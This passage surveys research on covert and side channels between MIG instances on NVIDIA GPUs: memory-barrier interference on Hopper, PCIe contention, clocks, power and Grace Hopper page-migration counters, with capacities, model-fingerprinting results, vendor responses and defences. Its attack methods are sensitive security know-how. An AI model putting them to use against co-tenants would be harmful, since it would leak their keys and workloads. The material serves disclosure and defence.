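It is also unclear whether the protection works when confidential mode is off. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a joint presentation by NVIDIA and Microsoft, states that Hopper has additional hardware protections between MIG partitions when the mode is on, but it does not name the TLB. If the TLB's protection is one of these, an operator who uses MIG on an H100 with confidential mode off does not have it.

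Operators also could not have turned on confidential mode for a MIG instance. The 2023 white paper presents confidential MIG instances as one of the H100's uses, but Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA had not released a driver for them. An updated white paper from August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, lists only modes that assign whole GPUs to a virtual machine. At that time, a TLB fix that depended on confidential mode would therefore not have protected anyone sharing a GPU through MIG.

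Gu and colleagues cite the same 2023 white paper for NVIDIA's claim that it has mitigated cache attacks, and they then built a timing attack across the L2 partitions of an H100. They had to run the attack with confidential mode off, so it does not disprove a claim about that mode. But it shows that NVIDIA's description of a boundary is weak evidence that the boundary blocks every signal, which is another reason to want a test.

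Their L2 experiments cannot settle the question for the TLB. A program that checks for missing cache lines can use far less memory than the upper TLB levels are likely to cover, so it might never depend on the last level. A direct test would access enough pages in one instance to overflow the upper levels, then check whether a program in another instance could slow those accesses down. Zhang and colleagues' published reverse-engineering tools would be a starting point, although newer GPUs may organise their page tables and TLBs differently.

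There is no known independent test of TLB isolation between instances on Hopper or Blackwell, though one may exist. NVIDIA's remark to Gu and colleagues about stronger isolation on Blackwell concerned their memory-barrier attack, so it is not evidence about the TLB. The TLB channel has been demonstrated on the A100, and operators who put rival tenants on an H100 or B200 have to rely on NVIDIA's word that it is gone.

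## Can one instance still disturb another's L2 cache?

MIG gives each instance its own L2 slices, but a program in one instance can still slow down L2 accesses in another. Gu and colleagues found this on every Ampere and Hopper GPU they tested. Memory barriers, instructions that make earlier memory operations finish before later ones start, cause the slowdown. A barrier in one instance also triggers work in the L2 slices of all the others, and a receiver in any of them can detect the resulting delay.

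### What a memory barrier does

A GPU can complete memory operations in a different order than the program specifies. Suppose one thread writes a result and then sets a flag to tell a second thread that the result is ready. If the flag reaches memory first, the second thread may read old data. A programmer prevents this by putting a barrier between the two writes.

A barrier's scope determines which threads it covers. The narrowest scope is one thread block, a group of threads that runs on a single SM, so a barrier at this scope probably doesn't need the L2 cache. The two wider scopes do involve the L2. A GPU-wide barrier covers threads on any SM, and a system-wide barrier also covers the CPU and other devices.

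Most GPU applications rarely execute a wide barrier directly, but almost all of them launch kernels constantly. Gu and colleagues found that on Hopper, launching a kernel has the same effect as a wide barrier.

### How a profiler exposed the barriers

The researchers started with Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's profiler, which uses hardware counters to report how many L2 requests a kernel makes. They profiled a very simple kernel in one instance of an H100 while a second instance was idle, and the profiler reported about 2,000 requests. They then tried various activities in the second instance.

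Ordinary memory accesses there had no effect, but repeated kernel launches raised the count to about 43,000, and several memory-management calls raised it almost as much. The profiler should have counted only requests from the kernel it was profiling. Its breakdown by request type showed that nearly all the extra requests were barriers, although the profiled kernel contained none.

To confirm the cause, Gu and colleagues replaced the kernel launches with a program that executed barriers directly. GPU-wide barriers in one instance raised the other instance's count of GPU-wide barriers from under 1,000 to as many as 194,000. System-wide barriers raised its system-wide count to as many as 104,000, while thread-block barriers had no effect. Because GPU-wide and system-wide barriers each raised the matching count, the barriers themselves are almost certainly the source of the extra requests.

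Gu and colleagues think that a wide barrier triggers an operation in the L2 slices of every instance, and that the profiler attributes it to whichever kernel it is measuring. They do not explain why NVIDIA's hardware would do this. One plausible reason is that an SM on an undivided GPU may have unfinished writes in any slice, so a barrier has to reach all of them. Under MIG, a tenant's writes go only to its own slices, but NVIDIA may have kept the original behaviour.

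A wrong count in a profiler matters little if only administrators can use the profiler, so the researchers checked whether an ordinary program could detect the barriers by timing its own memory accesses.

### A delay of about eleven cycles

Barriers in one instance slightly slow loads in another. The effect appeared only when the program in the second instance had many loads in progress at once, and it was larger when the data was already in the L2. The table shows the results on the H100. A strong load is a variant of the load instruction that NVIDIA's compiler uses when a program requires ordering guarantees.

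| Repeated activity in the other instance | L2 requests counted | Delay to ordinary loads | Delay to strong loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | none | none |
| Launching kernels | 43,000 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Freeing GPU memory | 39,000 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Filling GPU memory with a value | 35,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Copying data | 32,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Creating and destroying CUDA contexts | 4,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

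Strong loads took roughly 1,570 cycles in these experiments, so a 0.7% delay is about 11 cycles, too few for a customer to notice. Stores slowed by less than 0.1% in every test.

The average delay is almost the same for ordinary and strong loads, but ordinary load times vary so much that measurements with and without barriers overlap. Strong loads have steadier timing, so the two sets of measurements are clearly separate and a receiver can usually recognise a barrier without averaging many readings.

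It is not clear why strong loads are steadier, and Gu and colleagues could find no official description of them. A CUDA function that skips the L1 cache compiles to a strong load, but skipping the L1 cannot be the whole explanation because the ordinary loads in the comparison also got their data from the L2. Removing strong loads from the instruction set would not close the channel, because a receiver with enough time could average many ordinary loads instead.

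The number of barriers depends on how often a program launches kernels. Using more threads per kernel or filling a larger buffer did not change that number. A neighbour can therefore tell when a program launches kernels, but has to infer what they do from the pattern of launches.

### How much the covert channel carries

The sender launches kernels repeatedly to send a one and stays idle to send a zero. The receiver times strong loads in its own instance. The two programs can run on different CPUs in the same server.

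On the H100, the channel's capacity peaked at 1.57 kbit/s, about a twentieth of the capacity of Zhang and colleagues' TLB channel on an A30. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key would take about 0.16 seconds, and sending the 16 GB language model from the earlier comparison would take about two and a half years.

A sender could probably exceed 1.57 kbit/s by executing barriers directly instead of launching kernels. Directly executed barriers delayed ordinary loads by up to 3.2%, about five times as much as kernel launches did, but Gu and colleagues did not report a bit rate for a sender that used them. They chose kernel launches because ordinary programs also launch kernels, which let them reuse the method as a side channel.

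Other tenants add more noise to this channel than to the TLB channel, because on Hopper every program that launches a kernel also causes barriers, and the receiver cannot distinguish them from the sender's. Gu and colleagues measured the channel's capacity while one or two other workloads launched kernels at a fixed rate.

| Kernel launches per second | Capacity with one other workload | Capacity with two other workloads |
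|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 kbit/s | 0.93 kbit/s |
| 2,000 | 1.05 kbit/s | 0.87 kbit/s |
| 3,000 | 0.97 kbit/s | 0.77 kbit/s |

Even the lowest of these rates could send a key in a third of a second. But real neighbours may be noisier than those in the noise test. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launched about 19,000 kernels. If that run took no more than three seconds, like the runs in the side-channel experiments, the model launched over 6,000 kernels a second, twice the highest rate in the noise test. A GPU full of such neighbours might reduce the channel's capacity further.

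### What the side channel reveals about a language model

A language model runs as a long sequence of kernels, each performing one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Some kernels take longer than others, so the gaps between launches vary. Models with different designs produce different patterns of gaps, which an attacker in another instance can record by timing strong loads.

Gu and colleagues first tested whether an attacker could identify the model. They recorded 300 three-second traces for each of 20 models, varying the prompts, and trained a neural network to classify the traces. Its average F1 score in cross-validation was 94.28%, compared with about 5% expected from random guessing. F1 combines the share of a classifier's guesses that are right with the share of each model's traces that it finds. An attacker who knows the model can look for prompts known to make it misbehave.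 Some services also choose a model based on the user's request, so the choice of model can reveal something about the request.

The attacker can also estimate the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the model's answer from how long the model takes to generate it. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, and then generates its answer one token at a time. Kernels run longer during prefill, so launches are further apart and the signal is weaker. When generation starts, launches become more frequent and the signal gets stronger.

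For GPT-Neo 1.3B, the researchers could determine the exact length of answers between 30 and 100 tokens with 97.4% accuracy. This was possible partly because the model was slow. It took over 1.7 seconds to generate a 30-token answer, so each extra token added nearly 60 milliseconds.

Prompt length was harder to estimate because prefill time grows slowly with the number of tokens. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, the researchers could distinguish prompt lengths only in steps of about 15 tokens, with over 90% accuracy. Prefill for Llama-3.2 1B was so short that they considered estimating prompt length very difficult. Together, the lengths of the prompt and answer give some idea of the task. For example, a long prompt with a short answer suggests a summary.

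Gu and colleagues also tried the method on other workloads.

| Victim's workload | What the attacker had to identify | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a social network's graph | which of 5 graphs | 98.4% |
| Detecting objects in traffic-camera images | light or heavy traffic | 83% |
| Running a mixture-of-experts language model | which of 20 prompts | 99% |

The last result shows that the traces reveal more than prompt length, because all 20 prompts had the same number of tokens. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to one or more of many subnetworks, called experts. Different prompts spread their tokens across the experts differently, which changes the timing of the kernels. But the attacker had already recorded traces of the same 20 prompts and only had to match a new trace to one of them, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could read a prompt they had never seen.

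### How far the side channel applies

The main limit is batch size, the number of prompts a model processes together, which Gu and colleagues assumed to be one. In a larger batch, the answers finish at different times and the trace shows a drop after each one. An attacker could then list the answer lengths but could not reliably match them to prompts. Many servers also add new prompts to a batch as earlier ones finish, which would probably make the drops harder to distinguish.

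The researchers argue that a batch size of one is common on MIG because an operator with many users would rent more than a fraction of a GPU. This seems reasonable for a personal assistant or a small internal tool, but less convincing for a company that serves a small model to the public from half an H100, since batching lets the company answer more requests with the same hardware.

The 20 models tested were also all small, with up to about three billion parameters, and the classifier had been trained on examples of each. A real attacker might encounter a model outside this set, or one from the set running on different software. Serving software often uses CUDA graphs, for instance, which submit a group of kernels with one call. The paper does not report whether a graph causes one set of barriers or a set for each kernel. If it causes only one, the trace would contain much less detail.

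A third tenant could also add noise to the trace. The noise test measured only the covert channel's capacity, so it is unknown how well the attacker could identify models while other workloads are running.

None of these limits protects against the covert channel, since a sender doesn't need to run a language model at all.

### Hopper compared with Ampere

The H200 behaved like the H100 in every respect. On the older A30 and A100, barriers in one instance still delayed strong loads in another, but only the memory-management calls and the creation or destruction of CUDA contexts caused barriers. Kernel launches did not.

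A sender can execute barriers directly, so the covert channel works on both generations. Gu and colleagues did not give its capacity on Ampere. The side channel does not work on Ampere, because the victim's kernel launches leave no trace. It might still work against a program that constantly copies data, such as a model too large for its instance's memory. GPT-Neo 1.3B made about 900 copies in the run with 19,000 launches, so an attacker on an A100 who could detect only the copies would get far less detail.

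A tenant who moves from an A100 to an H100 may lose some privacy. NVIDIA says it has fixed the TLB side channel on Hopper, but Hopper exposes the timing of a tenant's kernel launches, which Ampere did not.

### NVIDIA's response

Gu and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA on 30 June 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report on 25 July and asked them to keep it confidential for three months. It lifted the embargo on 13 October, and they presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026.

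NVIDIA gave the researchers no details of any plan to fix Hopper. It said Blackwell weakens their signal, but no independent test of this is known. NVIDIA does not appear to have published an advisory or a fix for the barrier channel since then. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues later reported a different leak between MIG instances, NVIDIA replied that the leak was coarse-grained and not a security issue.

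The researchers got the same results with every driver they tested, from version 560.35.03 to 570.172.08, and with CUDA versions 12.0 to 12.8. But the newest of these drivers came out in July 2025, within weeks of the report to NVIDIA, so the tests do not rule out a change in later versions.

A driver update might close the side channel. Kernel launches on Ampere do not cause these barriers, so NVIDIA may be able to avoid them on Hopper too, unless the newer hardware needs them. The update would not stop a covert sender, which can execute barriers in its own code. To close both channels, NVIDIA would probably have to change the hardware so that a barrier affects only the slices of the instance that issued it.

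Gu and colleagues also informed AMD, because the MI300X has its own partition mode. AMD investigated and told them it would publish a brief advising customers to follow established practices against side channels. AMD's list of security notices, *Security is a Priority*, includes a brief from 10 February 2026 called "AMD GPU Timing-Based Side Channels", which may be the promised one. AMD notes that publishing a brief does not necessarily mean its products are affected.

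### What tenants can do

Gu and colleagues suggest two defences that a tenant could adopt without waiting for NVIDIA, but they do not report testing either. The first hides the main application's barriers among extra ones. The tenant rents a second MIG instance and runs a program there that issues barriers at random times.

The main drawback is the second instance, which on an H100 takes up at least a seventh of the SMs and an eighth of the memory. The tenant could instead add barriers to the application, but barriers slow memory accesses in the instance that runs them far more than in other instances. Random noise becomes less effective if the attacker can record the same workload many times and average the traces.

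Extra barriers would be a weak defence against a covert channel. In the noise test, two busy workloads cut the channel's capacity by about half, which left more than enough to send a key. An operator might do better to issue barriers constantly at the hardware's maximum rate, so that a sender's barriers make no visible difference. The experiments suggest that such a maximum exists, because the profiler's barrier count stopped rising once enough threads were issuing them. It is unclear whether the limit applies to the whole GPU or to each instance separately. If it applies to each instance, the sender could still add to the total. Constant barriers would also slow everyone's loads. Gu and colleagues measured a slowdown of up to 3.2% with a single instance issuing barriers.

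The second defence is to combine an application's kernels into fewer, longer ones, so that the attacker has fewer launches to observe. Programmers sometimes do this to make their code faster, so it may also improve performance. But it takes a lot of engineering work, especially when the application depends on closed-source libraries that use many short kernels, such as cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks. It also protects only the tenant who does the work, and wouldn't stop a covert sender, who chooses its own kernels and would have no reason to combine them.

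## Do the host link, clocks and power connect instances?

MIG does not divide a GPU's link to the server or its power limit, so all instances share both. In 2024, Miao, Zhang and colleagues built a covert channel between instances over this link on an A100, described in *Veiled Pathways*. One instance's power use can also affect the others, but nobody is known to have used this to send a signal.

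### One link for every instance

Most data-centre GPUs connect to the server through PCI Express (PCIe), a standard link for add-in cards. The instances' separate copy engines compete for this link's bandwidth.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured this competition on a 40 GB A100 in *PCIe Bandwidth-Aware Scheduling for Multi-Instance GPUs*. A single instance copied data from the server at 21.14 GB/s. When two instances copied at once, each got 13.15 GB/s, and with three, each got 8.70 GB/s. The total was about 26 GB/s in both cases, so one copy engine can use most of the link's bandwidth by itself. The instances got equal shares whatever their size, so a tenant in the smallest instance can slow down a neighbour in a much larger one.

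A transfer takes about 60% longer when one neighbouring instance is also copying. A receiver can detect this slowdown far more easily than the 0.7% delay that memory barriers cause.

Miao and colleagues split an 80 GB A100 into seven instances and timed copies in one while up to six others were also copying. Transfer time grew roughly in line with the number of active instances. *Flex-MIG* (2025) reports that ordinary jobs spread over six instances also ran more slowly when more of those instances were on the same GPU, and attributes the slowdown to a saturated PCIe interface.

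Any workload that moves a lot of data to or from the server can affect workloads on other instances. AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* incorrectly tells customers that a workload on one instance cannot affect a workload on another.

### The PCIe covert channel

Researchers had already used PCIe contention to signal between virtual machines on GPUs without MIG. Miao and colleagues applied the idea to two MIG instances. The sender signals a one by copying data from the server and a zero by pausing. Meanwhile, the receiver keeps copying its own data and times each copy. Neither program needs administrator rights.

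The researchers reported three settings. The faster ones used smaller transfers, so each bit took less time. The capacities and key times in the table are calculated from the reported rates and errors.

| Raw rate | Error | Capacity | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 bit/s | 2.2% | 79 bit/s | 3.2 seconds |
| 1.5 kbit/s | 3.1% | 1.2 kbit/s | 0.2 seconds |
| 6.8 kbit/s | 3.3% | 5.4 kbit/s | 48 milliseconds |

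At its fastest, the channel has about a sixth the capacity of the A30's TLB channel and more than three times that of the H100's barrier channel. The error rate rose only from 2.2% to 3.3% while the raw rate rose more than seventyfold, so the channel may be able to exceed 6.8 kbit/s.

Miao and colleagues did not report how the channel performs when other tenants also use the link. Gu and colleagues consider PCIe attacks more vulnerable to noise than their own barrier attack, because other PCIe devices add traffic. A server's network cards and drives may share part of the GPU's route to main memory. But a sender can transmit more slowly, since even the slowest setting sends a key in a few seconds.

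### Why a model in GPU memory reveals little

The signal exists only while both programs are moving data over the link. A covert sender can copy meaningless data whenever it likes, but a side channel depends on the victim using the link.

A language model that fits in GPU memory uses the link heavily only when it loads. After that, the link carries prompts and answers. A 1,000-token prompt at four bytes per token is 4 KB, which takes well under a microsecond to transfer at the speed Tang and colleagues measured. Gu and colleagues also describe PCIe traffic as minimal in this case and the attack as challenging.

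The traffic is very different if the model does not fit in GPU memory. Some software keeps the weights in the server's memory and copies them to the GPU layer by layer as needed, which is called offloading. Generating one token can then move most of the model over the link. Tenants with small MIG instances have particular reason to offload, since a seventh of an A100 has only 5 or 10 GB of memory.

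Tang and colleagues ran Bloom-560m, a small language model, with offloading in up to seven instances. One copy of the model used about 30% of the link's bandwidth. With more than four copies running, the link was full and each copy generated text noticeably more slowly.

Miao and colleagues showed that an attacker in another instance can identify an offloaded model from its traffic. They recorded 60 runs of each of 12 language models, including GPT-2 and several versions of BERT. A classifier identified the model correctly 93.75% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

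Here the attacker reads a PCIe traffic counter every 20 milliseconds through NVML, NVIDIA's monitoring library, instead of timing copies. An operator could block access to that counter, but the attacker might still recover a similar trace by timing transfers, as the covert receiver does.

### The server's memory behind the link

A transfer that leaves the GPU also uses server hardware that separate tenants can share. The channel that Song and colleagues built between two GPUs worked because both GPUs' transfers reached the same memory controller.

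The signal depended on how widely the traffic was spread across memory, not just on the amount of data. When one GPU moved 4 GB/s to and from a small region of memory, the other GPU's reads took about as long as when the first was idle. When the first GPU spread the same traffic over many pages, the other's reads slowed by a median of 80 nanoseconds.

The likely cause is the input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which translates the addresses that devices use. It caches recent translations, as a GPU's TLB does. A transfer that touches too many pages overflows this cache, so the IOMMU has to read page tables from main memory, which delays other reads there. Turning off IOMMU translation removed the signal, and turning it on again restored it.

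This experiment did not use MIG, but instances on one GPU also send their transfers through the server's memory system. These instances may be more closely connected than Song and colleagues' GPUs, which had separate IOMMUs. If so, dividing the PCIe link's bandwidth between instances would leave a second path open, because a sender could vary the number of pages it touches without changing how much data it moves.

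Song and colleagues also tried their side channel on a production setup that served a language model with vLLM and used LMCache to store intermediate results outside the GPU. The setup's transfers came in short bursts, and the attacker could not detect enough to learn anything.

Instances may also share the path that handles page faults. A page fault occurs when a program tries to access a page of memory that is not currently available to it, and software on the server often has to help resolve it. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *Migraine*, about side-channel attacks on MIG through contention over page faults.

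### Hopper and Blackwell

No one is known to have tested the PCIe covert channel between instances on Hopper or Blackwell. These GPUs support a faster version of PCIe, which shortens each transfer, but instances still share the link, and NVIDIA does not list it among the parts that MIG separates.

The closest measurements come from the Hopper GPU in Grace Hopper, which connects to its CPU through NVLink-C2C, a much faster link than PCIe. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest instance's copy engine could copy data to the GPU at 44 GiB/s, while the whole GPU reached 333 GiB/s without MIG. Seven of these instances copying at once would need only about 308 GiB/s, so their copy engines should rarely compete for the link.

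But a kernel can also access the CPU's memory directly, without a copy engine. The smallest instance sent data to the CPU this way at 343 GiB/s, as fast as any larger instance. One tenant on the smallest instance can therefore fill the link in that direction, which would probably slow its neighbours' transfers noticeably. Nobody is known to have built a covert channel this way. Grace Hopper can also migrate pages over the link, which creates a separate path between instances.

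### Reserving bandwidth on the link

Miao and colleagues suggest giving each instance a fixed share of the link. A model by Darzi, Bharadwaj and Balija (2025), in *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters*, helps explain why this could work. If n tenants are transferring data at once and share the link equally, each one gets

b = min(B / n, g),

where B is the link's total bandwidth and g is an optional cap on each tenant. Without a cap, b falls whenever another tenant starts a transfer, and the receiver can measure the drop. Suppose the operator divides the GPU into seven instances and caps each at B/7. Then b is always B/7, however many of them are active, and the sender can no longer change the receiver's bandwidth.

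Real hardware doesn't match this model exactly. Two transfers that arrive at the same time might still delay each other briefly, even if both tenants stay under their caps.

The fixed shares would also waste bandwidth. On the A100 that Tang and colleagues tested, a seventh of the link is about 3.7 GB/s. A tenant loading a 4 GB model would wait about 1.1 seconds instead of 0.2, even if nobody else was using the link. Miao and colleagues expect a fixed division to reduce performance for this reason. They suggest that adjusting each tenant's traffic dynamically might reduce it less, but they did not test either approach. No known working system reserves PCIe bandwidth for each MIG instance.

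Existing tools manage the link for performance, not secrecy. Tang and colleagues built a scheduler that keeps link-heavy jobs on different GPUs, which shortened job completion times by about 18%. It places jobs using earlier measurements of each job type, so it would not stop a sender hidden in a job that normally uses the link little.

Darzi and colleagues built a system that moves or resizes instances and limits how fast a disruptive job can read from disk. On A100s serving a seven-billion-parameter language model, it reduced the 99th-percentile wait for the first token from 232 to 199 milliseconds but lowered throughput by 4%. It checks for problems only every one to five seconds and acts only when they persist, so a PCIe sender could transmit a key between two checks.

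### Clocks and media engines

Miao and colleagues also built channels through the GPU's memory clock and its engines for video and images. They demonstrated these channels between processes under MPS, so the results don't show a break of MIG. The key times in the table assume no errors.

| What the sender changes | Rate under MPS | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Memory clock | 0.5 bit/s | 9 minutes |
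| Video encoder use | 0.5 bit/s | 9 minutes |
| Video decoder use | 2 bit/s | 2 minutes |
| JPEG engine use | 2 bit/s | 2 minutes |

The memory-clock channel ran on an RTX 3080, a desktop card that does not support MIG. The card slows its memory clock when idle and speeds it up when any process launches a kernel. The sender controlled how long the clock stayed fast, and the receiver read the clock speed through NVML.

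Miao and colleagues point out that dividing the memory between tenants would not close the channel, because one clock drives all the memory. But the channel works only if the card becomes idle between signals, and on a busy shared GPU any other tenant's work would keep the clock fast. The researchers did not demonstrate the channel on a data-centre GPU.

In the media channels, the sender gives an engine more or less work, and the receiver reads how busy the engine is. The same readings can reveal what someone who is not cooperating is doing. On a desktop computer, they revealed with 89% accuracy which of 40 video-heavy websites a person was visiting. On an A100, the JPEG engine's activity differed between image-recognition networks during training, since a larger network takes longer to process each image before moving to the next.

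Under MIG, two tenants should never share a media engine, so they cannot slow each other down there. A monitoring tool could still reveal one tenant's use of an engine to another if it reports usage for the whole GPU. The PCIe traffic counter leaked information between instances this way. Miao and colleagues do not report a similar leak for media engines under MIG. An operator could prevent one by restricting access to the readings.

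### Power

A GPU lowers its clock speed when it reaches its power limit, and the power drawn by all its instances counts towards that limit. Schieffer and colleagues measured the effect on Grace Hopper's GPU, which has a 700 W limit. One job training a small GPT-2 model on the whole GPU drew 500 to 650 W. Seven copies of the job, each in its own instance, together drew more than 700 W, and the GPU repeatedly reduced its clock speed.

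MIG had the opposite effect on a quantum-computing simulation that depends mainly on memory bandwidth. When the simulation ran on the whole GPU, it reached the power limit and the clock fell from 1,980 to 1,815 MHz. Seven copies in separate instances drew at most 670 W, and the clock did not fall.

Schieffer and colleagues describe shared power delivery as a side channel for interference, but they measured only power, clock speed and performance. All seven instances ran the same job, so the experiment doesn't show how much one tenant can slow the others by changing its own load. A sender with one small instance controls only part of the GPU's power use, so it could probably cause a slowdown only when its neighbours' work had already brought the GPU close to its power limit. Changes in that work would then add noise to the signal.

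A covert channel through power would probably be slow as well. Miao and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used the clock of a GPU's compute units and reached only 0.1 bit/s, because the changes in clock speed were small. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key would take about 43 minutes, which is still short enough to matter if the sender can run undisturbed for an hour.

A receiver without access to power and clock readings could time a fixed calculation instead. It would need a timer that runs independently of the compute clock, because a cycle counter slows down along with the work it measures. An operator could remove the variation by fixing the clock at a speed the GPU can sustain with every instance fully loaded. Tenants would then lose the extra speed they get when their neighbours are idle.

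## Does page migration on Grace Hopper cross instance boundaries?

NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chip can move data from CPU memory to GPU memory automatically. All MIG instances on the chip share the hardware counters that trigger these moves and the driver that carries them out. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used each of these shared components to send messages between instances at about 8 kbit/s. NVIDIA does not consider this a security issue.

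### How Grace Hopper decides to move a page

Grace Hopper, which NVIDIA sells as the GH200, joins a 72-core Arm CPU to a Hopper GPU. Each has its own memory. The GPU can also read the CPU's memory directly over the NVLink-C2C link, but much more slowly than its own. In *Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC*, Schieffer, Wahlgren and colleagues (2024) measured 3.4 TB/s from GPU memory and 375 GB/s from the CPU to the GPU over the link. A GPU program that keeps reading the same data from CPU memory will therefore run faster if the chip moves that data to GPU memory.

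The GPU counts its own accesses to each region of CPU memory. When a count reaches a threshold, 256 by default, the GPU interrupts the CPU. The NVIDIA driver then decides whether to move the page and, if so, uses a copy engine to transfer it. Each page is 64 KB, and the driver may also fetch neighbouring pages that it predicts the program will need.

The program keeps running while the page moves. On an otherwise idle machine, it accesses CPU memory another 20 to 30 times before the move is complete. Its reads then become much faster, so it can time them to tell whether the page has moved and how long the move took.

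The counters matter only for memory that a program allocates with ordinary functions such as C's malloc. Most AI software instead reserves GPU memory explicitly, and reading that memory does not involve the counters.

### How the researchers found the shared counters

In the main experiment, one process brought a page's counter close to the threshold, and a second process then touched many pages of its own, each fewer than 256 times. The first process then made its remaining accesses. If the GPU had kept the page's counter, the page moved. If the GPU had reassigned the counter to one of the second process's pages, the count restarted from zero and the page did not move.

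Migration began to fail when the second process touched about 360 to 380 pages. This threshold was the same whether the two processes shared an undivided GPU or ran in separate MIG instances, so MIG does not divide the counters.

Further tests found 256 counters in eight sets of 32. Each counter covers 2 MB of physical memory, and the physical address determines the set. The second process could not choose its physical addresses, and some of its pages shared a counter. That probably explains why it had to touch well over 256 pages.

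To map this structure, Nazaraliyev and colleagues modified the driver so that pages kept the same physical addresses across trials. A tenant could not modify the driver, but the finished channels need only ordinary user privileges.

A page's access count can also persist after the process that produced it exits. In one test, a process accessed a page 128 times and exited, and a new process then accessed the same physical page another 128 times. The page moved if a third process had kept the GPU in use throughout, but not if the GPU had been idle between the two runs, because the driver clears the counters only when a process starts on an idle GPU. On a GPU with several busy tenants, the counters might rarely be cleared.

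### Two ways to send a bit

The first channel works by displacing counters. The receiver brings one of its pages close to the threshold, waits, and then makes the last few accesses. To send a one, the sender touches enough of its own pages to displace the receiver's counter, so the receiver's page stays in CPU memory. To send a zero, the sender does nothing and the page moves.

The second channel uses delays in the driver. The driver handles migration requests in several sequential steps and uses the same work queue for page faults. Some steps need locks that other operations, such as memory allocation, may be holding. The sender triggers migrations to keep the driver busy, and the receiver measures how much longer its own page takes to move.

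Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested both channels with messages of 10,000 random bits. The capacities and key times in the table are calculated from their results.

| Channel | Raw rate | Error | Capacity | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters, one set | 8,500 bit/s | 1.5% | 7.5 kbit/s | 34 milliseconds |
| Counters, two sets | 15,500 bit/s | about 5% | 11.1 kbit/s | 23 milliseconds |
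| Driver delays | 8,100 bit/s | 4% | 6.1 kbit/s | 42 milliseconds |

With one set, the counter channel has almost five times the capacity of the H100's memory-barrier channel and about a quarter the capacity of the A30's TLB channel. A second set raises the raw rate by 82% but the capacity by only 47%. The receiver then requests more migrations, which delay one another in the driver and cause more errors.

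The driver channel delivered the message in only about half of the runs, so it is less reliable than its error rate suggests. The researchers attribute the failures to the difficulty of controlling how busy the driver is. A sender can repeat a failed message, but if each attempt has an even chance of success, the average capacity falls to about 3 kbit/s, which is still enough to send a key in a tenth of a second.

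The paper does not report how either channel performs when other tenants are busy. A tenant that keeps its data in GPU memory should hardly disturb the counters. The driver channel is probably more sensitive to other tenants, because launching kernels and allocating memory can delay migrations.

### What the side channels reveal

The same two signals also work as side channels. In most of the experiments, the attacker repeatedly triggered migrations in its own instance and recorded the delays. A classifier then compared the recording with earlier examples. The table gives the best F1 score for each type of work.

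| Victim's work | Signal | What the attacker had to identify | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's sample GPU programs | driver delays | which of 25 programs | 93.6% |
| Language models | driver delays | which of 20 models | 93.7% |
| CPU benchmarks | driver delays | which of 25 benchmarks | 89.0% |
| GPU benchmarks | displaced counters | which of 10 benchmarks | 94.5% |

For the last row, the researchers had to change the victim's programs to allocate memory with malloc. Otherwise, the programs might not have used the counters.

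The language-model result partly carried over to another cloud. A classifier trained on CloudLab, a research cloud, identified 72% of the recordings from Lambda, a commercial one, although the two machines had different driver and CUDA versions. The classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, so an attacker would have to be watching then. The researchers also rescaled the data from each machine separately, which an attacker could do only after making several recordings on the victim's machine.

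The attacker could also estimate how many tokens a model had processed, counting the prompt and the answer. For Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, the average error was 4.6 tokens. But the test used only new recordings of the same 20 prompts that the researchers had used to calibrate the method, and the model handled one prompt at a time. The estimate also depended on a pattern that appears when the program shuts down its work on the GPU. A server that keeps its model loaded between requests might not produce that pattern after each answer.

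The CPU result is the most surprising, because the victim did not use the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute it to mmap_lock, a lock in the Linux kernel. The driver needs this lock to look up a page, and a program that is changing its own memory layout can make the driver wait. But each process's address space has its own mmap_lock, so the lock explains how a program can delay its own migrations but not how it delays another tenant's. Tenants in this setup share a CPU, an operating system and a driver, any of which could carry the signal, so it is unclear whether changing the GPU driver alone would remove the channel.

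The researchers also describe a more precise attack, which they leave for future work. If the attacker and victim had pages in the same 2 MB of physical memory, the pages would share a counter, and the attacker could estimate to within 5% how many times the victim had accessed its page. But the attacker would first have to obtain memory next to the victim's, and an ordinary program cannot see physical addresses.

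### Would separate drivers help?

Each tenant in these experiments had a MIG instance and a container. Containers restrict what a program can see and use, but all the containers on a server share its operating system and therefore one NVIDIA driver. With vGPU, each tenant's virtual machine has its own driver. NVIDIA does not support vGPU on the GH200, so Nazaraliyev and colleagues treat a container with its own MIG instance as the strongest isolation available to tenants sharing that GPU.

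Separate drivers would not divide the counters, because the counters are part of the GPU and track physical addresses. The counter channel should therefore still work as long as tenants can use automatic migration. If the vGPU software turned migration off, the receiver would have nothing to measure.

The driver channel would lose its current queue. But the vGPU manager, a program on the host, still handles requests from every virtual machine, and the researchers warn that the delays might reappear there. They also cite Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida's 2026 paper on page-fault attacks, *MIGraine*, which found leakage even between MIG instances belonging to separate vGPUs. Separate drivers evidently do not remove every shared path, although NVIDIA describes such vGPUs as running "without competing for shared resources".

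Researchers may soon be able to test this on Grace Blackwell, the successor to Grace Hopper. In the September 2025 KVM Forum talk *NVIDIA vGPU Support on Grace Blackwell Superchip*, an NVIDIA engineer described a design that assigns MIG instances to separate virtual machines. NVIDIA certifies virtualization software for Arm-based Grace Blackwell systems but does not list Grace Hopper, so Grace Hopper owners may never get the same option.

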